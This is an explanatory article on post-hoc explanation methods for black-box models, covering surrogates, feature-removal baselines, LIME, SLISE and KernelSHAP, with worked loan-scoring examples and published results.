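# Hybrid White-Box and Black-Box Frameworks for Explaining a Trained Model from Its Inputs and Outputs

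## What can be learned from a model's inputs and outputs

Hybrid white-box and black-box frameworks explain the outputs of a trained machine-learning model without examining its internals. They pair the model with a second component that people can read, such as a short list of rules, a small linear formula or a map of the regions in an image. An analyst gives the model chosen inputs, records the outputs, and works out from the differences how much each part of an input mattered.

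Suppose a bank has trained a large model on past loans. The model takes an applicant's income, existing debt, age and years in work (its features) and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance of repayment. One applicant scores 0.41, the bank refuses her, and she wants to know why. Regulators also have an interest in explanations. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as one sign of a growing demand for them. There is also reason to question credit scores themselves. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart at the three big US credit bureaus.

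### Black boxes, white boxes and surrogates

A black box is a trained model that an analyst can run on chosen inputs to obtain outputs, without using its internals. The model may be too complicated to follow, or its owner may offer access only through an interface. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) notes this restriction on access for the language model GPT-3. A query is one input sent to the black box, together with the output it returns.

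A white box is a component that a person can read directly to see how it reaches its output. Guidotti and colleagues find that researchers recognise only a few kinds: decision trees, rules and linear models. Even a model of one of these kinds can be too large to read, such as a decision tree with ten thousand branches.

"White-box" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. Khan, Nayebpour and colleagues (2022) use both meanings within a few paragraphs of *Explainable AI*. In one, white-box approaches are simple decision trees, rule-based models and linear regressions. In the other, they are approaches with access to a network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or gradients (the rates at which its output changes with small changes in values such as its inputs or weights). A model can be readable without being accessible, or accessible without being readable. A lender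 could publish every weight of a network with 100 million parameters, and analysts would still be unable to read it, while a ten-line rule list could be easy to read but hidden from outsiders on a vendor's server. The hybrid frameworks need a readable component, but not access to the black box's weights or gradients.

A surrogate is a white-box model fitted to a black box's outputs. To build one for the loan model, an analyst sends in 5,000 real or invented applications, records the score for each, and fits a small decision tree to those scores rather than to the record of who repaid. The surrogate is global if it covers a whole dataset and local if it covers only inputs close to one application.

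Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues measure it the same way as accuracy, but use the black box's outputs in place of the true answers. If the tree and the model agree on 4,600 of the 5,000 decisions to approve or refuse, fidelity is 92%. That figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, and it may not hold for applications unlike the 5,000. Matching outputs also don't establish that the two models work the same way. Koujalgi and colleagues object to the whole approach on these grounds. They argue that a second model fitted to input-output pairs, without looking inside the original, can help people understand the original but is a poor tool for debugging it.

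### Three ways to join readable and opaque parts

Fitting a surrogate is one way to combine a white box with a black box. LIME, for example, fits a small linear model around a single prediction.

A bank may instead know only part of its own decision procedure. For example, it might refuse a loan if model A estimates the chance of default at above 20%, or if the requested sum exceeds five times the income that model B estimates. Staff wrote these rules and can read them, but the two models are opaque. Explaining a refusal then means working out what drove each model's output and how those outputs led to a refusal under the rules.

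A predictor can also split the applications between short rules and a black box. The rules decide the clear cases, for example by refusing anyone with three missed payments in the past year, and the black box decides the rest. Passing an application to the black box is called deferral, and the share of inputs that the rules decide is the predictor's coverage.

A surrogate describes another model's decisions and can be wrong about them. A policy rule, or a rule that settles a clear case, is part of the decision procedure, so reading it gives the actual reason, but only for the part of the process it governs.

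Masking methods fit this scheme less well. A mask is a list of zeros and ones marking which features or image regions to remove and which to keep. RISE, a method for images, feeds a classifier many randomly masked copies of a picture and scores each region by the average output over the copies that kept it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which places 26 explanation methods in one framework, describes RISE as a plain average with no fitted model. The only readable parts of RISE are therefore that average and the heat map drawn from it.

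Authors also disagree about what "hybrid" means. Koujalgi and colleagues sort explanation techniques into opaque-box, transparent-box and hybrid. Their example of a hybrid technique clusters the outputs of a network's hidden layer and then fits a decision tree to each cluster, which requires access to the internals. They classify LIME as opaque-box. Khan and colleagues call LIME "greybox", meaning that part of the system is known and part has to be learned from data. They reserve "hybrid" for pooling the scores for single predictions into a description of a whole model. A reader therefore learns little from the label unless the author also says which part is readable, which is opaque and how the two connect.

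### The removal function

A contribution, or attribution, is the number a method assigns to a feature or region as its share of an output. The methods that Covert and colleagues bring together all find this number by removing features and observing how the output changes.

In practice removal takes some contriving, because most models need a complete input. The loan model has no score to give for an application with the income field missing. So the analyst has to define what the output would be if only some features were available. Write S for the set of features to keep and R for the rest. The removal function v(S) is the model's output when the analyst keeps only the features in S. (Covert and colleagues write F(x_S) for the same thing; v(S) is common in later papers.)

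Their definition requires v to equal the model's ordinary output f(x) when every feature is kept. It also requires v(S) to depend only on the kept features, so changing the original value of a removed feature does not change it. Some well-known techniques break the second condition. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so information from the supposedly removed region still reaches the model.

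Besides how to remove features, the designer of a method must choose which behaviour to track, such as the prediction for one input or the error over a whole dataset, and how to combine the values of v into one score per feature. Covert and colleagues show that these choices can be combined freely, and that methods their inventors presented as quite different often differ in only one of them.

### What to put in a removed feature's place

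The value or values that stand in for a removed feature are its baseline. Three ways of choosing them dominate:

- A fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_R). The kept features have their actual values x_S, and the removed ones take values from a single reference input r, such as all zeros, grey pixels or the average applicant.
- Values drawn independently of the kept features, usually called marginal or interventional removal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The analyst copies the removed features from other rows of the data, whatever the kept features happen to be, and averages the outputs.
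- Values drawn conditionally on the kept features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average runs only over values that occur together with what the analyst has kept.

A fixed baseline is the simplest to compute, requiring one query per subset, but also the easiest to get wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and a baseline of zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if men are coded as 0, but contributes −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model's predictions are exactly the same under both codings. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the baseline then represents a person who is half male and half female, which never occurs in the data.

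A similar problem arises with images. Covert and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and used zero, the value of an empty pixel, as the baseline. Replacing an empty pixel with zero changes nothing, so every empty pixel received a contribution of zero, even those in the gap at the top of a 4, which distinguishes it from a 9.

Both fixed and marginal baselines can also produce inputs that could not exist. Say the refused applicant is 23 and has worked for two years. If an analyst replaces her years in work with the average, perhaps 18, the resulting applicant would have started work at five. Marginal draws cause this problem only some of the time, because some replacement values will suit a 23-year-old and others will come from people near retirement. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative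 Game Theory* that marginal draws break the dependence between kept and removed features, so the model has to extrapolate into regions where the training data were sparse or absent. Its outputs there may have little to do with its behaviour on real applicants.

Conditional draws avoid this, because the replacement values for years in work come from other 23-year-olds. But they require the conditional distribution for every subset of features, which is typically unknown and has to be approximated, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes before trying pretrained models for the approximation. Averaging over matching rows works badly when features are numerous or continuous. There may be only one other applicant with exactly the same income and debt, and the average would then be based on her alone. *The many Shapley values for model explanation*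 (2019) reports that contributions based on conditional expectations are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

Conditional removal can also give credit to a feature that the model never uses, and better estimation would not fix this. Suppose a model returns years in work and ignores age, with both features scaled to variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For someone whose age is one unit above average, keeping only age leaves the marginal v(S) unchanged but raises the conditional v(S) by 0.8, because knowing the person's age shifts the expected years in work. The 0.8 comes from the formula that Fumagalli and colleagues derive for linear models.

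Researchers disagree mainly about whether that 0.8 is a mistake. Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal. They treat v(S) as an estimate of the outcome given partial information and prove that, for a given data distribution, only conditional averaging keeps those estimates consistent with the laws of probability. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favours conditional removal, arguing that fixed and marginal baselines give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so unconditional expectations are the right notion and attempts to "improve" on them with conditional ones are flawed.

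The two camps seem to be answering different questions, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) likewise says that whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data depends on its purpose. The 0.8 is useful to an auditor who suspects that loan scores track age through some proxy, but not to an applicant who wants to know what the formula did with the information on her form. Covert and colleagues concede that other ways of removing features may be preferable for understanding the model's own mechanism.

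The conditional and marginal versions are the same when features are independent, so how much they disagree depends on the data. Covert and colleagues measured the disagreement on census records with 12 features, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a separate model on every subset of features as the best available substitute for true conditional removal. Fixed baselines gave contributions that were very different from this reference. Marginal draws came closer, and were sometimes about as close as a purpose-built approximation of the conditional distribution.

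The choice also affects tests of explanations. On 100 handwritten digits, the same team deleted pixels in order of supposed importance and measured how much the network's performance fell. Explanations scored higher if they had found the pixels that mattered. When the test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, explanations computed with a zero baseline scored 10.3, and those computed with approximate conditional removal scored 4.4. When the test itself used approximate conditional removal, the scores were 0.5 and 3.2, so each kind of explanation did better when the test removed pixels by the method used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that authors should report the assumptions along with the scores. That seems right, and the baseline is the obvious assumption to report first.

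### Removing one feature at a time

Even with the baseline settled, turning v(S) into contributions is not straightforward. Take a small scoring formula,

f = 2a + b + 4ac,

for an applicant with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of 0. One might read a as a steady job, b as a savings account and c as a clean repayment record. The term 4ac is an interaction, an effect of two features together that is not the sum of their separate effects: the clean record earns points only alongside the job. An analyst who can query the formula but not see it could fill in this table.

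| Features kept (S) | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 0 |
| a, b | 3 |
| a, c | 6 |
| b, c | 1 |
| a, b, c | 7 |

The obvious procedure, removing each feature in turn and recording the drop from 7, counts the interaction between a and c twice. Without a the output is 1, a drop of 6. Without b it is 6, a drop of 1, and without c it is 3, a drop of 4. The drops sum to 11, which is 4 more than the total to be explained. Removing either a or c eliminates the term 4ac, so both drops include its full value.

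Adding each feature alone to the empty set makes the opposite error. Feature a adds 2, b adds 1 and c adds 0, for a total of 3. This total omits the interaction, so c, the clean repayment record, appears to contribute nothing.

Changing the baseline changes the result again. If nearly all applicants have a clean record, the bank might reasonably set the baseline for c to 1 and leave the others at 0. One-at-a-time removal then gives drops of 6, 1 and 0. These sum to 7, but only because c now counts as normal and all the credit for the interaction goes to the job. If a and c always go together in the data, conditional removal gives both of them a drop of zero, since the value of either one reveals the other. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can leave a group of correlated features with almost no credit even when the group matters a great deal.

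Removing one feature at a time requires evaluating only as many reduced subsets as there are features. Accounting for every possible interaction can require evaluating every subset, which means 8 for the three features here and 4,096 for a model with twelve. Averaging over a distribution of baselines multiplies the number of queries for each subset. Practical methods therefore sample the subsets. Some, like RISE, average the outputs directly, and others fit a linear model to them. With suitable weights, the linear fit yields Shapley values, which come from game theory and add up to the difference between v with every feature kept and v with none kept.

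## How LIME fits a linear model around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. The linear model is the readable part. The black box can be any classifier or regressor, and LIME accesses it only through queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* on the premise that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

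### From masks to coefficients

An input first has to become a list of features that people recognise, whatever features the model itself uses. A text classifier may work on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, but LIME describes a document by the words in it. It divides a photograph into superpixels, small patches of similar colour. Each mask then has one entry per word or patch, and the original input is the mask of all ones. The procedure continues in five steps:

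1. Draw N random masks.
2. Build the altered input for each mask by deleting the masked words or greying out the masked patches, and send it to the black box.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks as its distance from the original grows.
4. Select at most K features, then fit a weighted linear regression of the black box's outputs on the mask entries for those features.
5. Read each coefficient as the contribution of its word or patch.

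Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here x is the input, f is the black box's output for the class in question, G is a family of readable models and g is one member of it. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For linear models g(z′) = w · z′, and the misfit is

L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

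The sum runs over the sampled masks z′, and z is the altered input for each mask. The proximity weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is zero for a model with up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite for a model with more, so it limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen ones by least squares.

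On a laptop in 2016, 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. To check that the explanations found the right features, the LIME team trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. But LIME can't find a cue that its readable features can't express. The team's example is a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The presence or absence of particular patches doesn't explain that label, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

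### How the kernel width changes the answer

The scoring formula f = 2a + b + 4ac, with the applicant at a = b = c = 1, has only eight masks, so an analyst can query all of them and leave sampling out of it. Suppose every mask has the same weight. The coefficient of each feature is then the average output over the four masks that keep it, minus the average over the four that remove it. For a this is (2 + 3 + 6 + 7)/4 − (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 4. The same sum gives 1 for b and 2 for c, and the full surrogate is

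g = −1 + 4a + b + 2c

The linear model is off by exactly 1 on every mask, because no sum of separate terms can reproduce the interaction 4ac. For the actual applicant, it gives 6 instead of the formula's 7.

If the weights fall with distance and D² is the number of removed features, a mask with r features removed has weight exp(−r/σ²). The coefficients become 2 + 4q, 1 and 4q, where q = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) is the share of the total weight on masks that keep any given feature. The 4q terms appear because adding a raises the interaction term by 4 only when c is present, which is true for a share q of the weight.

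| Kernel width σ | Weight with one feature removed | a | b | c | g with all kept (true value 7) | g with none kept (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 6.23 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.92 | 1 | 2.92 | 6.71 | −2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 5.93 | 1 | 3.93 | 7.00 | −3.86 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | −4 |

As the kernel narrows, the coefficients tend to 6, 1 and 4. These are the drops from removing one feature at a time, so together they count the interaction twice. The narrow model fits very well near the applicant but poorly far from her. Every row of the table is a correct solution to LIME's objective, so the coefficient for the clean repayment record can range from 2 to 4 depending on the kernel width, which the applicant will not be told. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the choice of neighbourhood as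 part of the definition of a LIME attribution.

In practice the neighbourhood is often wide. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default software for images, which keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the sampled images therefore have between 40 and 60 superpixels missing, and hardly any resemble the original. The default kernel still gives an image with half its superpixels missing a weight of about 0.5. A "local" explanation therefore doesn't describe the model's behaviour only on images very similar to the original.

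### The husky and wolf study

In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression to distinguish wolves from huskies using features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the bottom of the image showed snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like.

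Twenty-seven graduate students, who had each taken at least one machine learning course, looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

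Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change, though probably not for 13 more students noticing the snow. The study is good early evidence that LIME can expose this kind of shortcut to trained readers. It is weak evidence about subtler faults, because this one was crude and filled whole patches of the picture.

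A text experiment in the same paper is closer to a choice a practitioner might face. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, compared with 88.6% for a version trained on data the team had cleaned. On web pages from other sources, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. LIME's explanations showed that the original relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were in the atheism class. After comparing explanations, crowd workers without machine learning knowledge mostly picked the better classifier. They also did well with explanations from a simpler method that removes words greedily, but they did better with LIME's.

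### What the coefficients converge to

Tables of numbers need a different kind of mask, because a feature such as years in work has no obvious "off" state. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default software for this case. The software splits each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. To make an altered applicant, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve confined to that bin. The feature's mask entry is 1 if the bin contains the original applicant's value and 0 otherwise.

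Removing a feature here means moving its value to another bin, and even a kept feature loses its exact value. Keeping every feature therefore gives the average output over applicants in the same bins, whereas the definition of Covert and colleagues requires the output for the actual applicant. The software also draws each feature independently, so it can again produce impossible applicants, such as the 23-year-old with 18 years in work.

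As the number of queries grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derive an exact formula for them, which for a wide kernel reduces, after some rearrangement, to

β_j = E[f | feature j in the applicant's own bin] − E[f | feature j in another bin]

This is the same comparison of averages that gave 4, 1 and 2 for the scoring formula. Many of its consequences are reassuring. If the black box is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the true one. A feature the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations.

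But LIME can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that matters. Say the score rises by a fixed amount λ per year in work, and applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 40 years. The four bins then have averages of 5, 15, 25 and 35. For someone with 21 years, the coefficient is λ × (25 − (5 + 15 + 35)/3), or about 6.7λ. For someone with 19 years, who falls in the bin below, it is about −6.7λ. With five bins, both people are in the middle one, whose average of 20 equals the average of the other four, so the coefficient is zero however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this kind of test on a linear model with ten features, and changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

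It is hard to defend that the number of bins can change a large contribution to zero. The zero itself is not absurd for someone in the middle of the range, since an explanation that compares her with the average applicant would also attribute very little to her years in work.

The kernel width can do similar damage. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a simplified tabular version of LIME with the black box f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight irrelevant features. At a width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation but x₁ remained. This failure does not occur in the default version, where the width has no effect on the coefficients when the black box is linear. The width does matter when the black box is non-linear. For one such model trained on wine data, the sign of a coefficient changed as the width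 varied.

Step functions, which jump from one value to another at a threshold, cause worse problems, and decision trees are built from them. Garreau and von Luxburg warn of misleading artefacts for such models. For example, a model might score 1 for anyone with more than 22 years in work and 0 for everyone else. An applicant with 21 years scores 0. Her bin runs from 20 to 30 years, and about 88% of the values the software draws from it are above 22. The other three bins have average outputs of 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33. The formula gives her a coefficient of 0.88 − 0.33 = 0.55, so LIME reports a large positive contribution from the feature that caused her refusal.

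LIME has a different problem with images, where a finer segmentation makes the relevant superpixels look less important. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is bright. If the shape spans p superpixels, and removing any of them darkens it, each receives a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). That is 1 for a single superpixel, 1/8 for four and about 0.002 for ten. Removing any one of the ten would still switch the output from 1 to 0, but a random mask rarely keeps all the other nine, so the sample rarely shows this effect. LIME does still rank the relevant superpixels above the irrelevant ones.

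*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. One likely reason for the better result with trees is that a word is either present or absent, so no bin can straddle a threshold.

### Why two runs disagree

LIME draws its masks at random, so running it twice on the same prediction gives somewhat different coefficients and sometimes a different top five. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend drawing as many masks as possible to reduce this variation, and they prove that the coefficients converge as the number of masks grows.

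The number of queries needed is harder to determine. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a sample size proportional to d⁷ · exp(4/ν²)/ε² is enough, where d is the number of superpixels, ν is the kernel width and ε is the error the user will accept. Halving ε quadruples this number. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, which makes the bound too large to guide practice. But the bound is a worst case, and in their experiments with handwritten digits, the default 1,000 queries gave results close to the theory. A sample can still miss rare events. In the example with ten superpixels, only about one random mask in 1,000 leaves the shape intact, and the whole explanation depends on whether the sample includes such a mask.

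More queries remove only the random variation. The applicants with 19 and 21 years in work would still have opposite coefficients no matter how many queries LIME made. Other pairs of similar applicants on either side of a bin boundary won't always differ in sign, but their explanations are likely to be quite different. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measure the two problems separately. Stability is the average similarity between repeated explanations of one input, and regularity is the similarity between the explanations of neighbouring inputs. Neither measures whether the explanation is right, since a method that returned the same coefficients for every input would score perfectly on both.

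### Real data in place of invented inputs

Some of LIME's trouble comes from querying the black box on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, avoid this with a method called SLISE, which uses only existing rows and the black box's predictions for them. SLISE looks for a linear model that passes exactly through the prediction to be explained and comes within a tolerance ε of as many other rows as possible. Its loss is

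Σ H(ε² − r_i²)(r_i²/n − ε²) + λ₁‖α‖₁ + λ₂‖α‖₂

where r_i is the linear model's error on row i, n is the number of rows and α is the list of coefficients. H equals 1 for rows inside the tolerance and 0 for the rest, so rows that the model can't fit simply drop out. Each row inside the tolerance lowers the loss, and the λ terms keep the coefficients few and small. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm starts from a smoothed version of the problem and sharpens it gradually.

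SLISE's explanations are as easy to read as LIME's. In one example, a classifier marked a film review as negative although the reviewer had written "not bad". SLISE gave negative coefficients to "bad" and "couldn't", which shows that the classifier missed the negation. SLISE also doesn't sample a random neighbourhood, which removes that source of variation between runs.

SLISE gives up some ability to separate correlated features. If nearly everyone who has worked for many years is also older, few real rows distinguish the two features, and the λ₁ penalty tends to favour one of them. An auditor who wants to know which feature the formula uses would need the unusual combinations that SLISE avoids. The explanation may also be less local than it appears. Björklund and colleagues set ε so that the linear model fitted about half of the data, and a reader needs to know which half. SLISE also needs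 enough comparable data. The handwritten digits they used are all centred and similar in size, and they note that more complex images would require more data or a combination with other techniques.

### Splines and trees as surrogates

The other way to improve LIME keeps the invented inputs but replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) sample from a ball around the input, with more samples near the centre, so proximity determines where the samples fall rather than how much weight they get. They then fit a spline, a chain of straight segments whose slope can change at values called knots. This method's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's across five datasets, three kinds of black box and a range of kernel widths.

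The abstract gives a smaller figure, an average reduction of 32% against baseline methods. The difference seems to come from LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps the linear surrogate. LEMON's error was already 47% below LIME's, and the spline cuts the remaining error by about a third. On these numbers, better sampling improved fidelity more than the more flexible surrogate did. The test also favours both newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues measured error on 50,000 points from the same kind of ball that LEMON and the spline train on, while LIME had trained on a different distribution.

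They write that a spline is about as interpretable as a linear model, but their experiments measure error, not how well readers understand the explanation. A spline with one or two knots is probably readable. However, they reduce it to one number per feature by combining the coefficients of its segments, and that number can misstate the slope. Suppose the score falls by 2 per unit below some value and rises by 2 per unit above it. The spline describes this V shape with two coefficients of 2, and adding them gives 4, which isn't the slope anywhere on the curve. A plot of the curve would keep the gain in fidelity in a usable form, though the explanation would be longer.

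Trees handle interactions more naturally. A tree with six leaves reproduces 2a + b + 4ac exactly on all eight masks, and its branches show that the clean repayment record counts only alongside the steady job. But the tree doesn't give a single contribution for the record, because the record matters on only one side of the tree.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fit an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples and convert it into a small neural network. The network has one unit for each split, one for each leaf, and an output layer that holds the leaf averages. They replace the sharp splits with gradual ones and adjust the whole network to match the black box more closely. They report consistently higher fidelity than with traditional surrogates on several tabular datasets, and list heavier computation as the drawback.

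They also hold that the network remains readable because one can still trace a path from the root to a leaf, but this is exactly true only of the original tree. With gradual splits, an applicant near a threshold goes partly down both branches, and her output is a blend of several leaves. Any single path is therefore itself an approximation to the surrogate, and it is least accurate for applicants close to a threshold.

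## How KernelSHAP divides a prediction among features

Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a readable linear model to a black box's outputs on masked copies of one input. It differs in how it weights each mask and in requiring the coefficients to add up to the change in output they explain. With these two changes, the coefficients no longer depend on a kernel width and are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together.

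### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose we start from the baseline and add the loan applicant's features one at a time, crediting each with the change in output it causes. For the scoring formula f = 2a + b + 4ac, the credit depends on the order. If the steady job (a) is added before the clean repayment record (c), the job adds 2 and the record adds 4. If the record is added first, it adds nothing and the job adds 6. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

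| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Every row sums to 7, so the averages do too.

Twelve features have about 479 million orders, but many of them put the same features ahead of a given one. Grouping them gives the usual formula for d features:

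φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The job adds 2 when it comes first (weight 1/3), 2 when only b comes before it (1/6), 6 when only c comes before it (1/6) and 6 when it comes last (1/3), so the weighted average is again 4.

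If the applicant's record went bad, the prediction would drop by 4, because she would still have the job, yet the record's contribution is 2. A Shapley value is a share of a total, and it can differ a lot from the effect of changing one feature.

### The axioms

The main argument for this average is that no other rule has a certain set of properties. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) list Shapley's four axioms in *Shapley Values*:

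- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the difference between v with every feature kept and v with none kept.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same contribution.
- Dummy player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two, and multiplying v by a number multiplies the contributions by it.

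Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. For the scoring formula, the axioms determine the answer without any averaging. Linearity lets an analyst treat 2a, b and 4ac separately. Only the job affects 2a, so it gets 2, and only the savings account affects b, so it gets 1. In 4ac the savings account is a dummy, and the job and the record are interchangeable, so they get 2 each.

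Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a different list of three properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness means that any feature absent from the original input has a contribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of features, its contribution doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee claimed that these properties are enough and that symmetry is redundant. Van Batenburg (2025) disputes this in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, which gives a counterexample and restores symmetry to the list.

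A rule that always adds features in alphabetical order shows that something is missing. It gives the applicant 2, 1 and 4, as in the first row of the table. These contributions sum to 7, and the rule is consistent, since each contribution is a single difference that can only grow if the feature adds more. Yet the record gets the whole interaction only because c comes after a in the alphabet. The error doesn't affect the formula for Shapley values, but it does show that the equal split of 4ac is a separate assumption. A critic who thinks the job should get more than half can reject that assumption without giving up the other properties.

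Lundberg and Lee also checked whether people divide credit this way. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For someone with both symptoms, each has a Shapley value of 1, because a symptom adds 5 if counted first and subtracts 3 if counted second, which averages to 1. In another story, three men earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee report that the most common answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much more strongly with Shapley values than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is evidence that Shapley values match intuitions about fair shares in puzzles with two or three players, but it doesn't show whether they help anyone understand a model with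 fifty features.

### The regression behind KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's practical contribution was to obtain these averages from a regression like LIME's. (They note that an equivalent result already existed in econometrics.) KernelSHAP chooses the contributions φ_i that minimise

Σ w(s) × (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φ_i)²

The outer sum runs over every mask that keeps some features but not all of them, and the inner sum over the features the mask keeps. A mask that keeps s of d features has weight

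w(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d,s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d,s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s features. For s = 0 and s = d the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the linear model has to match v exactly on those two masks. Hence φ₀ = v(none), and the contributions must sum to v(all) − v(none).

With three features, w(1) and w(2) both equal 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, so the six remaining masks count equally. The contributions 4, 1 and 2 give these errors:

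| Features kept | v(S) | Linear model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| a, b | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| a, c | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The squared errors sum to 16, and no other split of 7 gives a smaller sum. For example, moving one point from any feature to any other raises it to 20.

LIME with equal weights also gave 4, 1 and 2, but its intercept of −1 made it miss the output by 1 on every mask, including the full input, so its squared errors sum to only 8. KernelSHAP fits partly masked inputs less closely because it must match the output exactly on the full input and the baseline. Its linear model is therefore a poor guide to the black box's behaviour near the applicant and is better understood as a way to compute averages.

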